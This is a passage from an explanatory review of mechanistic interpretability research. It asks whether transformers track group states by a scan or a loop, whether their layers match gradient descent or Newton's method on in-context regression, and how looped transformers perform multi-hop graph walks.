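Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then deteriorated sharply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative models, this length was the same for the full state and its parity. In parity-associative models, it was shorter for the full state, so the scan limited these models more than the parity count did. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, learned faster and ended with a lower loss.

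The same difference appeared in a small experiment that gradually lengthened the training sequences. Five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of 10 and then 25 moves all handled 25 perfectly. The two that turned out to be associative could already generalize to 50 moves, while the three parity-associative ones could not.

A scan can work on sequences much longer than those in training. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) built a scan into the architecture, so that the same learned operation joins every pair of stretches. On S5, this model kept its error low on such sequences, unlike GPT-2. An ordinary transformer has to learn a separate copy of the operation in each layer, and short sequences don't train the copies that join long stretches. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests that transformers on S5 can even learn largely separate solutions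 for each sequence length.

### What steers training

Li and colleagues found that the order of the training data alone sometimes determined which mechanism a model learned. Otherwise, architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms, whether or not they had first trained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had first trained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not.

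The difference appears early in training. Models that end up parity-associative learn the parity of every state across all 100 moves before they start to learn the states themselves. In associative models, parity accuracy and state accuracy improve together.

Training on another task first can push a model toward either solution. Training on parity first made untrained GPT-2 and Pythia models parity-associative, and it consistently did the same to text-trained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to become associative. Models first trained to predict the next item in sequences where some moves tended to occur together always became associative. Training on completely random sequences had no effect, and it is unclear why the structured sequences did. For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified models by how their accuracy changed with sequence length after 10,000 training steps, and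 did not repeat all the internal tests.

### When training stops at the cheap feature

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, describe models that learned an easily computed feature, such as parity, and little else. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 moves from a range of groups. On S3, the models identified the parity and then guessed, choosing the right state about 33% of the time when the parity was right. On S4, where 12 states share each parity, the figure was about 8.3%. On A5, which has no such feature, the models did no better than chance.

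The easily computed feature is not always parity. The 12 even reorderings of four objects (A4) fall into three classes of four, and a model can find the class by counting modulo 3. One model picked the right class 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time. A model would get 25% by finding the class and guessing among its four states, so this accuracy need not reflect partial tracking of the state. As a further check, Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier moves, which changed the models' predictions very little once the sequences were too long for exact tracking.

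More training barely helped, and after five million updates, a model on S4 could track the exact state for only the first nine moves. A simple scan that joins pairs once per layer covers at most 16 moves in four layers, so it could not cover all 100. But two rounds of counting could in principle solve S3 at this depth, and the models did not learn that solution either. This agrees with the results for Li and colleagues' models, which also lacked the fully parallel method.

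Partial knowledge also offers a way to tell a loop from a scan. Suppose a coin lies under one of five cups. A loop can track the coin alone, because the coin's current cup and the next move determine its next cup. A scan has to record where a later stretch of moves sends every cup, because the effect of that stretch on the coin depends on which cup the coin is under when the stretch begins. A scan can still track parity alone, because the parities of two stretches always determine the parity of both together. Zhang and Li prove that, in general, partial knowledge can be preserved when stretches are merged only if it corresponds to a normal subgroup, whereas step-by-step updating has no such restriction.

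Zhang and Li found only partial solutions that survive merging in standard transformers. Recurrent networks went through both these and partial solutions that only step-by-step updating allows. On A5, all six recurrent networks trained at suitable learning rates first tracked the positions of just two of the five objects, then learned the full state almost perfectly. One transformer on S4 also went through a stage that requires step-by-step updating, but its design fed internal vectors from earlier positions back into the model. Zhang and Li present the contrast as an observation about the models they trained, not as a limit on what transformers can do.

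A loop should also treat two histories alike once they lead to the same state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks trained on parity merge such histories in their internal vectors. A transformer showed no clear merging in its internal vectors, although its attention patterns became more alike.

### Choosing a task that can reveal a loop

A correct answer is evidence for a loop only if the network has no easier way to get it. Parity and the triangle task are poor tests because counting solves both. S5 rules out the constant-depth methods, at least for long inputs and if the conjecture holds, but the scan still solves it. The scan works for any group because composition in a group is always associative.

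A larger state might make a transformer less likely to learn the scan. In Liu and colleagues' general construction, vector width grows in proportion to the number of possible states, and a 20-bit memory has more than a million. A loop needs to hold only the current 20 bits. But a large state does not guarantee a loop, because some processes with many states have compact descriptions that a scan could use instead of full lists.

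For a fair test, the input also has to be short enough for a loop across layers to finish. Li and colleagues' 12-layer models could not have tracked all 100 moves this way, because twelve layers cannot take 99 steps one after another. Long's experiment, with six moves and eight layers, had enough layers for a loop. But a loop and a scan are hard to tell apart on very short sequences, so the most useful lengths are close to the number of layers in a reasonably deep model. Sharing weights between layers also favours serial solutions.

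Li and colleagues' negative result on loops is informative because they worked out beforehand what three other algorithms would look like. If they had tested only whether one more state becomes readable at each layer, all their models would have failed the test, and they could not have distinguished a scan from a table or a set of rules of thumb. The same probes and patches that failed to show a loop also showed reach that doubled with depth, which is positive evidence for a scan.

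## How closely do trained transformers match known numerical algorithms?

In the triangle task, the state is always one of six moves, so a probe's answer is either right or wrong. In numerical problems, the state is an estimate that improves with each step. Researchers can therefore run a known algorithm on the same problem and compare its estimates with those of the model's successive layers.

Most of this work uses linear regression as an in-context learning task, meaning that the model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The prompt lists inputs and outputs, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on, and ends with an input whose output the model has to predict. Each output is y = w · x, where w is a list of hidden numbers that changes from prompt to prompt.

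Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, showed that transformers trained to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt do so almost as well as least squares, the standard method. When the function has 20 coefficients, least squares makes no error once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Each prompt used new coefficients, so the model could not have memorised them.

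A known algorithm can help explain a trained transformer in two ways. Researchers can derive weights that implement the algorithm and check whether training produces them. Or they can ignore the weights and check whether the prediction at each layer matches the algorithm's prediction after some number of steps.

### Gradient descent and Newton's method

Let X be the table of example inputs, with one row per example, and y the list of outputs. With S = XᵀX, least squares finds the w for which S w = Xᵀy. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

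w_(k+1) = w_k − η(S w_k − Xᵀy)

Here η is the step size. Iterative Newton instead improves an estimate M of the inverse of S, and gets w by multiplying:

M_(k+1) = 2M_k − M_k S M_k, with w_k = M_k Xᵀy

Both fit the earlier definition of an iterative algorithm, although the input at every step is the same set of examples.

Suppose the prompt contains one example, x = 2 and y = 6, so the hidden number is 3. Then S is 4 and Xᵀy is 12. Suppose also that both methods start from an estimate of 1.5, half the hidden number, and that η is 1/8.

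| Step | Gradient descent: estimate | Error | Newton: estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.625 | 0.125 | 2.8125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 2.8125 | 0.0625 | 2.9883 | 0.0039 |

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − ηS, which is one half at this step size. Each step of Newton's method squares the error, because 1 − S M_(k+1) = (1 − S M_k)². Gradient descent would need seven steps to reach the error that Newton's method reaches in three, and the difference in step count roughly doubles with each further Newton step. Newton's method therefore saves steps much as a parallel scan does, but it is still a loop because it applies the same rule at every step.

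### One layer as one gradient step

The early claim was that transformers run gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, started from a construction for linear attention, a simplified form in which the weight between two positions is just the product of their vectors. Each example's position holds x_i and y_i, and the last position holds the new input x. The head multiplies each x_i by x, multiplies the result by y_i, and adds everything up:

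η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

This equals the prediction after one gradient step from w = 0. In the example above, with a new input of 1, the head computes 2 × 1 × 6 / 8 = 1.5. The layer also subtracts its new prediction for each example from that example's output, which here leaves 6 − 3 = 3. A second layer that repeats the calculation on this remainder adds 2 × 1 × 3 / 8 = 0.75, giving 2.25, the next estimate in the table. A stack of such layers would be a loop with one gradient step per layer.

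Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer, and its weights matched the construction after rescaling. Rescaling is legitimate here because doubling one weight matrix and halving the next doesn't change the layer's output. They also averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the model still worked. This is much stronger evidence than similar predictions, because averaging two unrelated sets of weights would normally produce a useless network.

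But one gradient step is not a loop. *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) proves that it is also the best a single layer of linear attention can do on this task. Successful training of a single layer therefore has to arrive at that step, so the result doesn't show which algorithm a deeper model would learn. For deeper models, von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps, and the match was weaker.

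### Lining up layers with steps

Fu, Chen and colleagues argue that deeper models behave more like Newton's method in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023). They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with ordinary attention on prompts with 20 hidden numbers and up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from every layer, they trained a new output layer for each and left the rest of the model unchanged. The predictions improved with depth, as they would in a loop across layers.

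They compared these predictions with each algorithm's in two ways. For the first, they listed each method's errors after one example, after two, and so on, and computed the cosine similarity between two methods' lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores the overall size of the errors, so 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 perfectly match 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05.

The second measure compares the weights that the predictions imply. Fu and colleagues kept the examples fixed, collected the model's predictions on many new inputs, and fitted a weight vector w to them. They computed the cosine similarity between this w and the algorithm's. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps at which the algorithm was most similar to the model.

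Fu and colleagues found that the best-matching Newton step rose by about three per layer from layer 3 to layer 9. The best-matching gradient descent step, sampled every 50 steps, rose from about 50 at layer 6 to roughly 200 at layer 7 and 900 at layer 9. They conclude that the model converges at about the same rate as Newton's method and exponentially faster than gradient descent. BFGS, another second-order method (one that uses curvature as well as slope), also kept pace with the layers, so they claim only that the model approximates some second-order method.

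### How much the similarity scores can show

High similarity between errors is easy to get. Layer 1's errors had a similarity of 0.92 with those of Newton's method after one step, but the implied weights had a similarity of 0. This is probably because a model that has made no progress predicts values near zero, so its errors are roughly the correct outputs with the sign reversed. An algorithm that has barely started makes nearly the same errors.

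Very different algorithms can also score about equally well. Fu and colleagues tested conjugate gradient, which chooses each new direction so it does not undo earlier progress. It needs more steps than Newton's method but fewer than gradient descent. The table shows the similarity of errors at the best-matching step, or the first such step if several tie.

| Layer | Newton step | Similarity | Conjugate gradient step | Similarity |
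|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.923 | 2 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 4 | 0.930 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.954 | 7 | 0.957 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | 12 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.988 | 24 | 0.990 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | 37 | 0.994 |

Conjugate gradient scores at least as high as Newton at each of these layers. The argument for Newton is based on the spacing of the steps, which is roughly even for Newton but steadily widens for conjugate gradient. We would expect even spacing if every layer did the same amount of work.

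The spacing depends on matches that the researchers chose after seeing the results, and some of these are imprecise. For layer 8, every sampled number of gradient steps from 400 to 1,000 gives a similarity of 0.982. Newton steps 16 to 19 also tie, at 0.988. The Newton ties cover too few steps to remove the trend, but the figure of three steps per layer is only approximate.

The scores can still distinguish a method that uses all the examples at once from one that takes them in turn, but they are much less informative about which all-at-once method a model uses. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same task, and its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which updates its estimate using only the latest example. The LSTM's similarity was 0.954 to online gradient descent and 0.920 to Newton, compared with 0.806 and 0.991 for the transformer. The LSTM's predictions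 also did not improve from layer to layer.

A model's final error is even weaker evidence of which algorithm it runs. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a very small trained transformer reached an average squared error of 0.000058, about the same as four steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5. Yet under the known construction, the network seems too small to run four steps. A transformer can also reach a good answer without improving an estimate step by step. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds one that approximates the least-squares formula directly, using layer normalisation (an operation that rescales each vector to a standard size) for the division.

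### Speed as evidence

Fu and colleagues argue from convergence speed, which is better evidence than similarity. Mathematicians have proved lower bounds on the number of steps needed by any method that uses only gradients. If a model converges in fewer layers than this minimum, its layers cannot each be taking one such step, even if its errors resemble those of a gradient method. From layer 3 to layer 8, the transformer's error fell at an accelerating rate, as it does with Newton's method. The error then levelled off, which Fu and colleagues attribute to it being so small that reducing it further would barely improve the training loss.

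Fu and colleagues also tested ill-conditioned problems, in which the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Half of the directions had a variance of 100 and half a variance of 1. Gradient descent overshoots in the high-variance directions unless its step size is small, and a safe step size removes at most about 2% of the error per step in the low-variance directions. Newton's method corrects for the difference in variance, so it slows down only slightly. Fu and colleagues chose the directions at random for every prompt, so the model could not learn one fixed correction.

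Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these problems. The 12-layer transformer performed about as well as 21 steps of Newton's method, the same number as on the easier data. This rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, though not every method that computes gradients. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges as fast as a second-order method. Whether to call the transformer's method gradient descent or Newton is therefore partly a matter of terminology, and it is more useful to ask whether the layers apply the same rule.

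### Fitting Newton into a transformer

Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run k steps of Newton's method with k + 8 layers. Three layers prepare the first estimate, each of the next k performs one step, and the last five produce the prediction. By comparison, the general-purpose machine described at the start needed 13 layers for a single step.

The construction avoids storing M, which with 20 hidden numbers would have 400 entries. Instead, the position of each example holds its input x_t together with the product M x_t. A step of Newton requires M S M x_t, and attention can compute this as a sum over all the examples:

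M S M x_t = Σ_j (M x_j)(x_j · M x_t)

The product in the second bracket is the attention weight, and M x_j is what the head copies. The layer subtracts half of this sum from M x_t, and the MLP doubles the result, giving 2M x_t − M S M x_t. The vectors need to grow only in proportion to the number of hidden numbers. Fu and colleagues found a similar requirement in trained models with one head per layer. With 20 hidden numbers, vectors of 32 or 64 entries were enough to imitate least squares, but smaller ones were not.

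However, the trained model cannot be using this construction. With twelve layers, the construction could run only four Newton steps, while the model's later layers match about 20. It also uses a different attention function and lets every position read the whole prompt. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a slower version for linear attention, which needs two layers per step. Neither construction explains how one layer could perform three Newton steps.

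The trained layers may apply a stronger rule than Newton's method. Each Newton step squares the error, so three steps raise it to the eighth power. Giannou and colleagues describe a family of algorithms that raise the error to the n-th power in one step, with Newton's method as the case n = 2. They found that trained transformers beat Newton's method in the early layers and compared them with the faster algorithms in this family. Layers that applied the rule for n = 8 would match every third Newton step without computing the steps in between.

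*NLAFormer* (2025) constructs a transformer that performs a step of conjugate gradient, the closest rival to Newton's method in the table. The existence of weights that implement Newton's method is therefore no reason to favour it over conjugate gradient.

### Where the match breaks down

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained transformers keep working when the numbers change, as a general algorithm should. They first trained models of increasing depth, up to 64 layers, on problems with five hidden numbers. If each layer ran a step of an algorithm, adding layers should keep reducing the error. The models at first improved faster than gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues would predict, but 64 layers were hardly better than 32. The squared error stalled at around 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent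 reached an error almost a million times lower.

They then gave a 12-layer model problems whose hidden numbers were about ten times larger than in training, which made the outputs ten times larger too. The model's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. Gradient descent, Newton and least squares all scale their predictions with the outputs, so for a fixed number of steps their squared errors should grow only a hundredfold. The model's predictions clearly did not scale with the outputs.

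This shows that the model had not learned a general solver, but it may have approximated one within its training range. Liu and colleagues trace the imprecision to multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's method rely on. Two-layer transformers learned to copy values and to apply fixed linear functions with a squared error of about 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers only reached 10⁻⁶ when multiplying two numbers. They prove that one layer of ordinary single-head attention cannot multiply exactly for all inputs. A model that runs the right loop with inaccurate multiplication would also stop improving at some depth, and could fail badly on larger numbers.

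To get around this, they built three-layer models from operations that can multiply, including linear attention, and trained them to perform one gradient step. Applying such a model repeatedly reached a squared error of around 10⁻¹³. Because the training target was the result of a gradient step, this shows that a model can learn the step, but not that it would do so without being given that target.

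Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs rather than their size. They trained GPT-2-style models on 20-number inputs that varied in only 10 of 20 directions, then tested them on inputs that used the other 10. The transformers failed on these inputs, although least squares treats all directions alike. They failed in much the same way when training restricted the hidden numbers instead of the inputs. Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how the models generalise.

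The first failure could come from the weights that process the model's inputs, rather than from the algorithm that follows, because those weights never had to handle the missing directions. The second is harder to explain that way, since the training inputs covered every direction. But in that case, ignoring the directions that never mattered was the best strategy in training. It seems most likely that the models' procedure incorporates facts about their training data, which a textbook solver would not do. Hill and colleagues also found that even on familiar data, the models' errors levelled off orders of magnitude above those of least squares.

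### Reading the rule from the weights

At least in simple models, examining the weights can settle questions that predictions leave open. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with only linear attention to fill in missing blocks of matrices, a task that includes regression. They worked through the trained layers algebraically and found that the weights perform the same update rule when the model can see all the data, when it can use only limited updates, and when the data are spread out. They also proved that the rule converges at a second-order rate when all the data are available.

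This is better evidence for a loop than a similarity score because it identifies the rule itself. It also suggests that fast convergence doesn't require Newton's exact formula. The algebra works because linear attention uses only multiplication and addition. The models Fu and colleagues studied also have softmax attention and MLPs, which have no comparably simple expansion.

An intervention could test the rule in those models. Suppose a researcher replaces the estimate after one layer with a worse one whose error is 0.5. If each layer does the work of three Newton steps, the next layer should reduce the error to 0.0039. If the layers instead add corrections computed from the original prompt, the added error should persist to the end. Fu and colleagues compared outputs but didn't change the estimate inside the network. Doing so would first require finding where the model stores it, which the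 similarity scores don't reveal.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to language models. Fu and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues, who found that language models given examples in a prompt behave much like models fine-tuned on those examples by gradient descent, and Shen and colleagues, who argue that real language models do not learn from prompts this way. The regression models trained only on regression, always in the same format. A language model has to infer the task from the prompt, and most of its tasks have no known algorithm whose steps researchers could compare with its layers.

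### Repeating one layer

In the untied models above, each layer could have learned a different rule. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, instead trained a single layer to solve the regression task through repeated passes, so every pass used the same weights. This looped model, with 0.79 million weights, matched a standard 12-layer transformer with 9.48 million.

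Each pass adds the original prompt P back to the internal vectors Y before applying the layer M:

Y_(t+1) = M(Y_t + P)

Giving the model the examples again on every pass corresponds to the way gradient descent and Newton's method return to the examples at every step. Without this, the model had to preserve the examples in its own vectors, and its predictions quickly deteriorated once it ran for more passes than in training. With it, the predictions settled at a fixed point and stayed there beyond the trained number of passes. Models trained with too few passes could still diverge later, and one trained with 12 passes, the same effective depth as the standard model, did not match the standard model's accuracy.

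Part of this stability comes from the training. In the version Yang and colleagues settled on, the model ran for 20 passes and the loss covered the last 15, so the model had to reach a good answer early and keep it. Training did not require the answer to hold after pass 20, so its stability there is evidence that the model had learned a rule that converges.

The speed of convergence suggests that a pass does more than one ordinary gradient step. With the same number of hidden numbers and examples, Fu and colleagues found that gradient descent took hundreds of steps to match a transformer's later layers. But gradient descent, Newton's method and conjugate gradient all converge to the least-squares solution, so a model that ends up close to it could have followed any of them, or another rule it learned.

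## When the same layers are reused, does each pass perform one step?

Following a graph's arrows from node to node is a better task than regression for studying a looped model's method, because the correct node at each step is known. Two 2026 studies trained small looped transformers on this task and tracked which node the models had reached after each pass.

### Eight passes against 32 layers

Sesodia and colleagues used rings of 16 nodes. Each prompt lists the ring's arrows in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops. If the ring contains 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from node 3 lead to node 9. Every prompt has a new ring, so the model cannot memorise routes. Training covered walks of 1 to 15 hops and scored only the output of the last layer, so the model never received the intermediate nodes as targets.

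The main experiment compared a four-layer block run eight times with an untied 32-layer transformer. Both have an effective depth of 32, but the looped model has 3.2 million weights and the untied one 25.7 million. A seed counted as a success if the model got at least 80% of answers right at every number of hops. The table shows how many seeds succeeded at each learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

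| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 passes | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 seeds | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The untied model appears incapable of the task at the highest learning rate. At 0.0003 it usually succeeds, although it takes somewhat longer on average (55,000 training steps against 45,000). Two of five untied seeds also succeeded at the highest rate when Sesodia and colleagues added a training loss at layers 8, 16 and 24. An untied stack can therefore represent a solution, and the advantage of sharing weights is that training succeeds over a wider range of learning rates.

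The number of repeats mattered as well as the total depth. At the highest learning rate, blocks of two, four and eight layers, each repeated to an effective depth of 32, succeeded in at least four of five seeds. A 16-layer block run twice never did, nor did any model with an effective depth of eight or less.

The two designs differed in more than weight sharing. The looped models also received a signal indicating the current pass, and some of their weights started at zero. Three of four looped seeds still succeeded without the signal, but the starting weights may account for part of the gap between the designs.

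The evidence on longer walks is limited. On rings of 32 nodes, three looped models were trained from different seeds. One learned walks of up to six hops, one learned only single hops, and one learned none. All three untied models learned only single hops.

Sharing weights has a clearer benefit when the model has to recall facts from training instead of reading them from the prompt. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 facts linking one entity to another, and on two-hop questions that combined some of them. They then tested the models on questions combining facts that had appeared only individually in training. A four-layer block run twice learned to answer these questions, but an eight-layer model without shared weights never did, however long it trained. It could find the intermediate entity but not take the second hop. Kohli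 and colleagues explain that nothing in training required its later layers to store a fact that was never used as a second hop. In a looped model, both hops use the same stored facts.

### A staircase and a late burst

Sesodia and colleagues trained probes after every layer, at the position just before the answer, to find out how the ring models reached their answers. The table gives the first layer at which the probes could identify each node of a four-hop walk. All six models used a learning rate of 0.0003, and each answered at least 98% of these questions correctly.

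| Model | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, first seed | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, second seed | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, third seed | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, first seed | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, second seed | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, third seed | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped models, the nodes along the route become readable in stages. Each pass is four layers long, and in the first seed the nodes become readable in passes 2, 3, 4 and 5. In the third seed, two nodes become readable in pass 3. In the untied models, hardly anything is readable for most of the depth, and then the whole route becomes readable within a few layers. In the third untied seed, the answer became readable one layer before the node that leads to it, although a gap of one layer could easily come from the cut-off used to call a node readable.

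The untied models may do work before the burst that the probes miss. The probes read a single position, and a model could assemble stretches of the route elsewhere in the prompt and combine them later, as in the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found. Untied models may also be late to put information into readable form. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, found a similar delay when models recalled single facts about invented people, a task that involves no walk. Half of the information that eventually became readable was readable only after 81–88% of the layers in untied models, compared with 23–65% in looped models of the same width and effective depth.

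In both studies, the timing also depended on which outputs were scored during training. The extra losses at layers 8, 16 and 24 produced a staircase in the untied ring model, though with uneven steps. When Massoli and colleagues scored the output of every pass, each with its own readout, single facts became almost fully readable after the first pass. A staircase therefore comes partly from the training set-up.

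### When there are fewer passes than hops

If each pass performed one hop, a model with four passes could not complete eight hops. Sesodia and colleagues tested this by varying the block size while keeping the effective depth at 32.

With two layers and 16 passes, two of three seeds advanced about one hop per pass on an eight-hop walk. They finished by pass 12, and no further nodes appeared in the remaining passes. With four layers and eight passes, all three seeds stayed close to one hop per pass, but they needed two passes for the first hop and caught up by making two hops in a later pass. With eight layers and four passes, the models made several hops in a single pass and finished in the last one. The differences are much smaller when counted in layers, since the walk took up to 24 layers in the first case and up to 32 in the other two, or roughly three to four layers per hop.

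The staircase does not always appear. The remaining seed with 16 passes answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, although nodes 2 to 7 never became readable.

A 16-node ring also allows a shortcut, because 12 hops forward lead to the same node as four hops back. In one of the 16-pass models, probes could read all 12 nodes on the forward route, with a peak selectivity between 0.92 and 0.96. For the three nodes on the backward route, selectivity peaked at 0.29. The model apparently took the longer forward route, as it would if it kept following arrows.

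Other looped models also take several steps per pass. Kohli and colleagues trained a four-layer block on walks through stored facts, lengthening the walks each time the model mastered the current length. The block learned up to 13 hops with six passes and up to 16 with eight. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that on group tasks, the number of steps a model takes per pass follows the number that training requires. Le and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations report hops and passes separately, for both training and testing.

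### Continuing from someone else's node

The donor tests described earlier check whether the model uses the nodes on the staircase. Suppose one run starts at node 3 and should end at 9, while a donor run on the same ring starts at 0 and should end at 7. If the donor's state replaces the first run's state after the second pass, the first run outputs 7 instead of 9. In four of five seeds, this worked at least 97% of the time if the copying happened late enough, but in the fifth it worked only 46–70% of the time.

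The copied state might already contain the answer 7, so a donor from a different ring is more informative. Suppose the donor also starts at 3, but its ring contains 3→5→8→1→12, while the original ring contains 8→4→10. After two hops, the donor is at 8. The model should write 10 if it continues from 8 along the original ring's arrows, or 12 if the copied state already contains the donor's final answer.

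This version mostly failed. Only one eight-pass seed beat chance (about 6%), with the combined answer appearing at most 19% of the time, and no 16-pass seed beat chance. The models may still use the arrows, and the test may have failed because the copied vectors carry other information about the donor's ring that no longer fits. Both explanations of the successful test therefore remain possible.

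In the many seeds where the logit lens could not follow the walk, it usually showed only the final answer. Sesodia and colleagues suggest this could be one reason a study that used no trained probes found little sign of a chain of steps in the looped language model Huginn.

A node can also be readable but of little use to the next pass. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, trained a looped model on two-hop questions about stored facts, with one pass for each hop. After the first pass, the model's output layer gave the middle entity a probability of essentially 1. Yet the model answered only 71.1% of new questions correctly, and only 8.3% when the facts had never appeared in combination. The vector from the first pass pointed in a rather different direction from the vector the model uses when it reads the same entity as a token. When the researchers blended in the token's vector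 between the passes, accuracy rose to nearly 100% on both sets without retraining, which shows that the second pass could already perform its hop when it received the entity in a suitable format.

Massoli and colleagues ran a more selective patching experiment on Kohli and colleagues' six-pass model. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of ten relations to follow. The researchers changed only the part of the vector that a probe uses to identify the current entity, replacing it with the same part from a donor question with the same relations still to follow. One further pass carried the change forward by two or three hops. The next two entities on the donor's route were then the probe's top choice in 81–98% of cases and the third in 31–71%, while the fourth hardly changed.

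The final answer matched the donor's in 79–99% of cases. As on a shared ring, this is also the answer to the donor's own question, but when the replacement was made before the fifth pass, the answer almost never appeared until that pass. The model therefore seems to have worked it out after the swap. When the donor had reached the same entity by a different route, the model still gave the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. A loop requires this because only the current state should affect the rest of the walk.

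### Different speeds with the same weights

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, asked whether a model could take steps of different sizes with the same weights. They trained two-layer blocks to follow up to eight arrows in either eight or six passes, and again scored only the final answer. After every pass, they applied the model's output layer and recorded how far its most common prediction had moved around rings of ten nodes. The table begins with the second pass because the first has no clear starting point.

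| Passes in training | Nodes advanced per pass, from pass 2 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 at every pass | 5 of 12 |
| 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 of 12 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 of 12 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 5 |

Fewer than half of the eight-pass models took one step per pass, even though the longest walk had exactly eight hops. Several changed how many steps they took per pass partway through, and some reached the answer early and kept it for the remaining passes.

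The models missing from the table were more irregular, with apparent jumps of up to eight nodes. These jumps are hard to interpret because the output layer can miss nodes that a probe would find, as it did in most of Sesodia and colleagues' seeds, and because a jump of eight forward on a ten-node ring looks the same as a jump of two back.

### Steering a frozen block

The weights are the same in every pass, so whatever changes the speed must come from the vectors that enter the block. Wu and colleagues tested this on the six-pass model in the last row of the table. They let it finish an eight-hop walk, froze its weights, and inserted a small trained layer J before one extra pass:

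h_7 = F(J(h_6))

F is the frozen block, and h_6 is the set of vectors after six passes. J has 25,088 trained weights and applies the same linear change to the vector at each position. It cannot move information between positions, so the frozen block has to look up the arrow.

Wu and colleagues trained one version of J to make the extra pass advance one node and another to make it advance two. Without J, the extra pass advanced one node in 48.2% of cases. On new graphs, the one-hop version raised this to 99.6%, and the two-hop version made the pass advance two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The same block can therefore take one step or two, depending on the state it receives. Because the block has two layers, two hops may need only one lookup per layer.

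The control did not last beyond a few applications. Applying the one-hop version twice gave the right node in 93.6% of cases, but accuracy fell to about 56% after a third application. After eight applications of either version in mixed order, accuracy was about 10%, the chance rate for ten nodes. J was trained only on states that the model produced by itself, and J's own output apparently drifted away from those states. The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found between passes may be a milder case of the same problem.

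Which steps could be chained also depended on the model, and steering worked best when it matched what the block already did. The three six-pass seeds that normally advanced two nodes at a time could chain two-hop steps with 85–98% accuracy, but one-hop steps with only 18–23%.

### Where a head looks and what it finds there

Wu and colleagues copied either a head's attention pattern or its whole output from one run into another. This separated the positions the head attends to from the information it retrieves from them.

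Suppose run 1 has reached node C, and its graph contains C→D. Run 2 has reached A, and its graph contains A→B and C→E. The arrows that leave a given node appear at the same positions in both prompts. Each run is about to take one more hop, so run 1 should answer D and run 2 should answer B.

| Copied from run 1 into run 2 | Arrow the head reads | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A→B in run 2 | B |
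| Attention pattern | C→E in run 2 | E |
| Head output | C→D in run 1 | D |

E is the telling result because neither run would normally give it. The model can produce E only by attending where run 1 attended and reading what run 2 contains. With one selected head in each of three models, copying the attention pattern gave E in 77.8% of cases on average, and copying the output gave D in 80.9%. These figures cover only cases where both runs had correctly identified their current and next nodes beforehand.

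The model combines a location from one run with an arrow from the other, which is close to the result that the test with two different rings failed to produce in Sesodia and colleagues' models. Copying the pattern succeeds where copying the state failed, perhaps because it transfers the location and little else.

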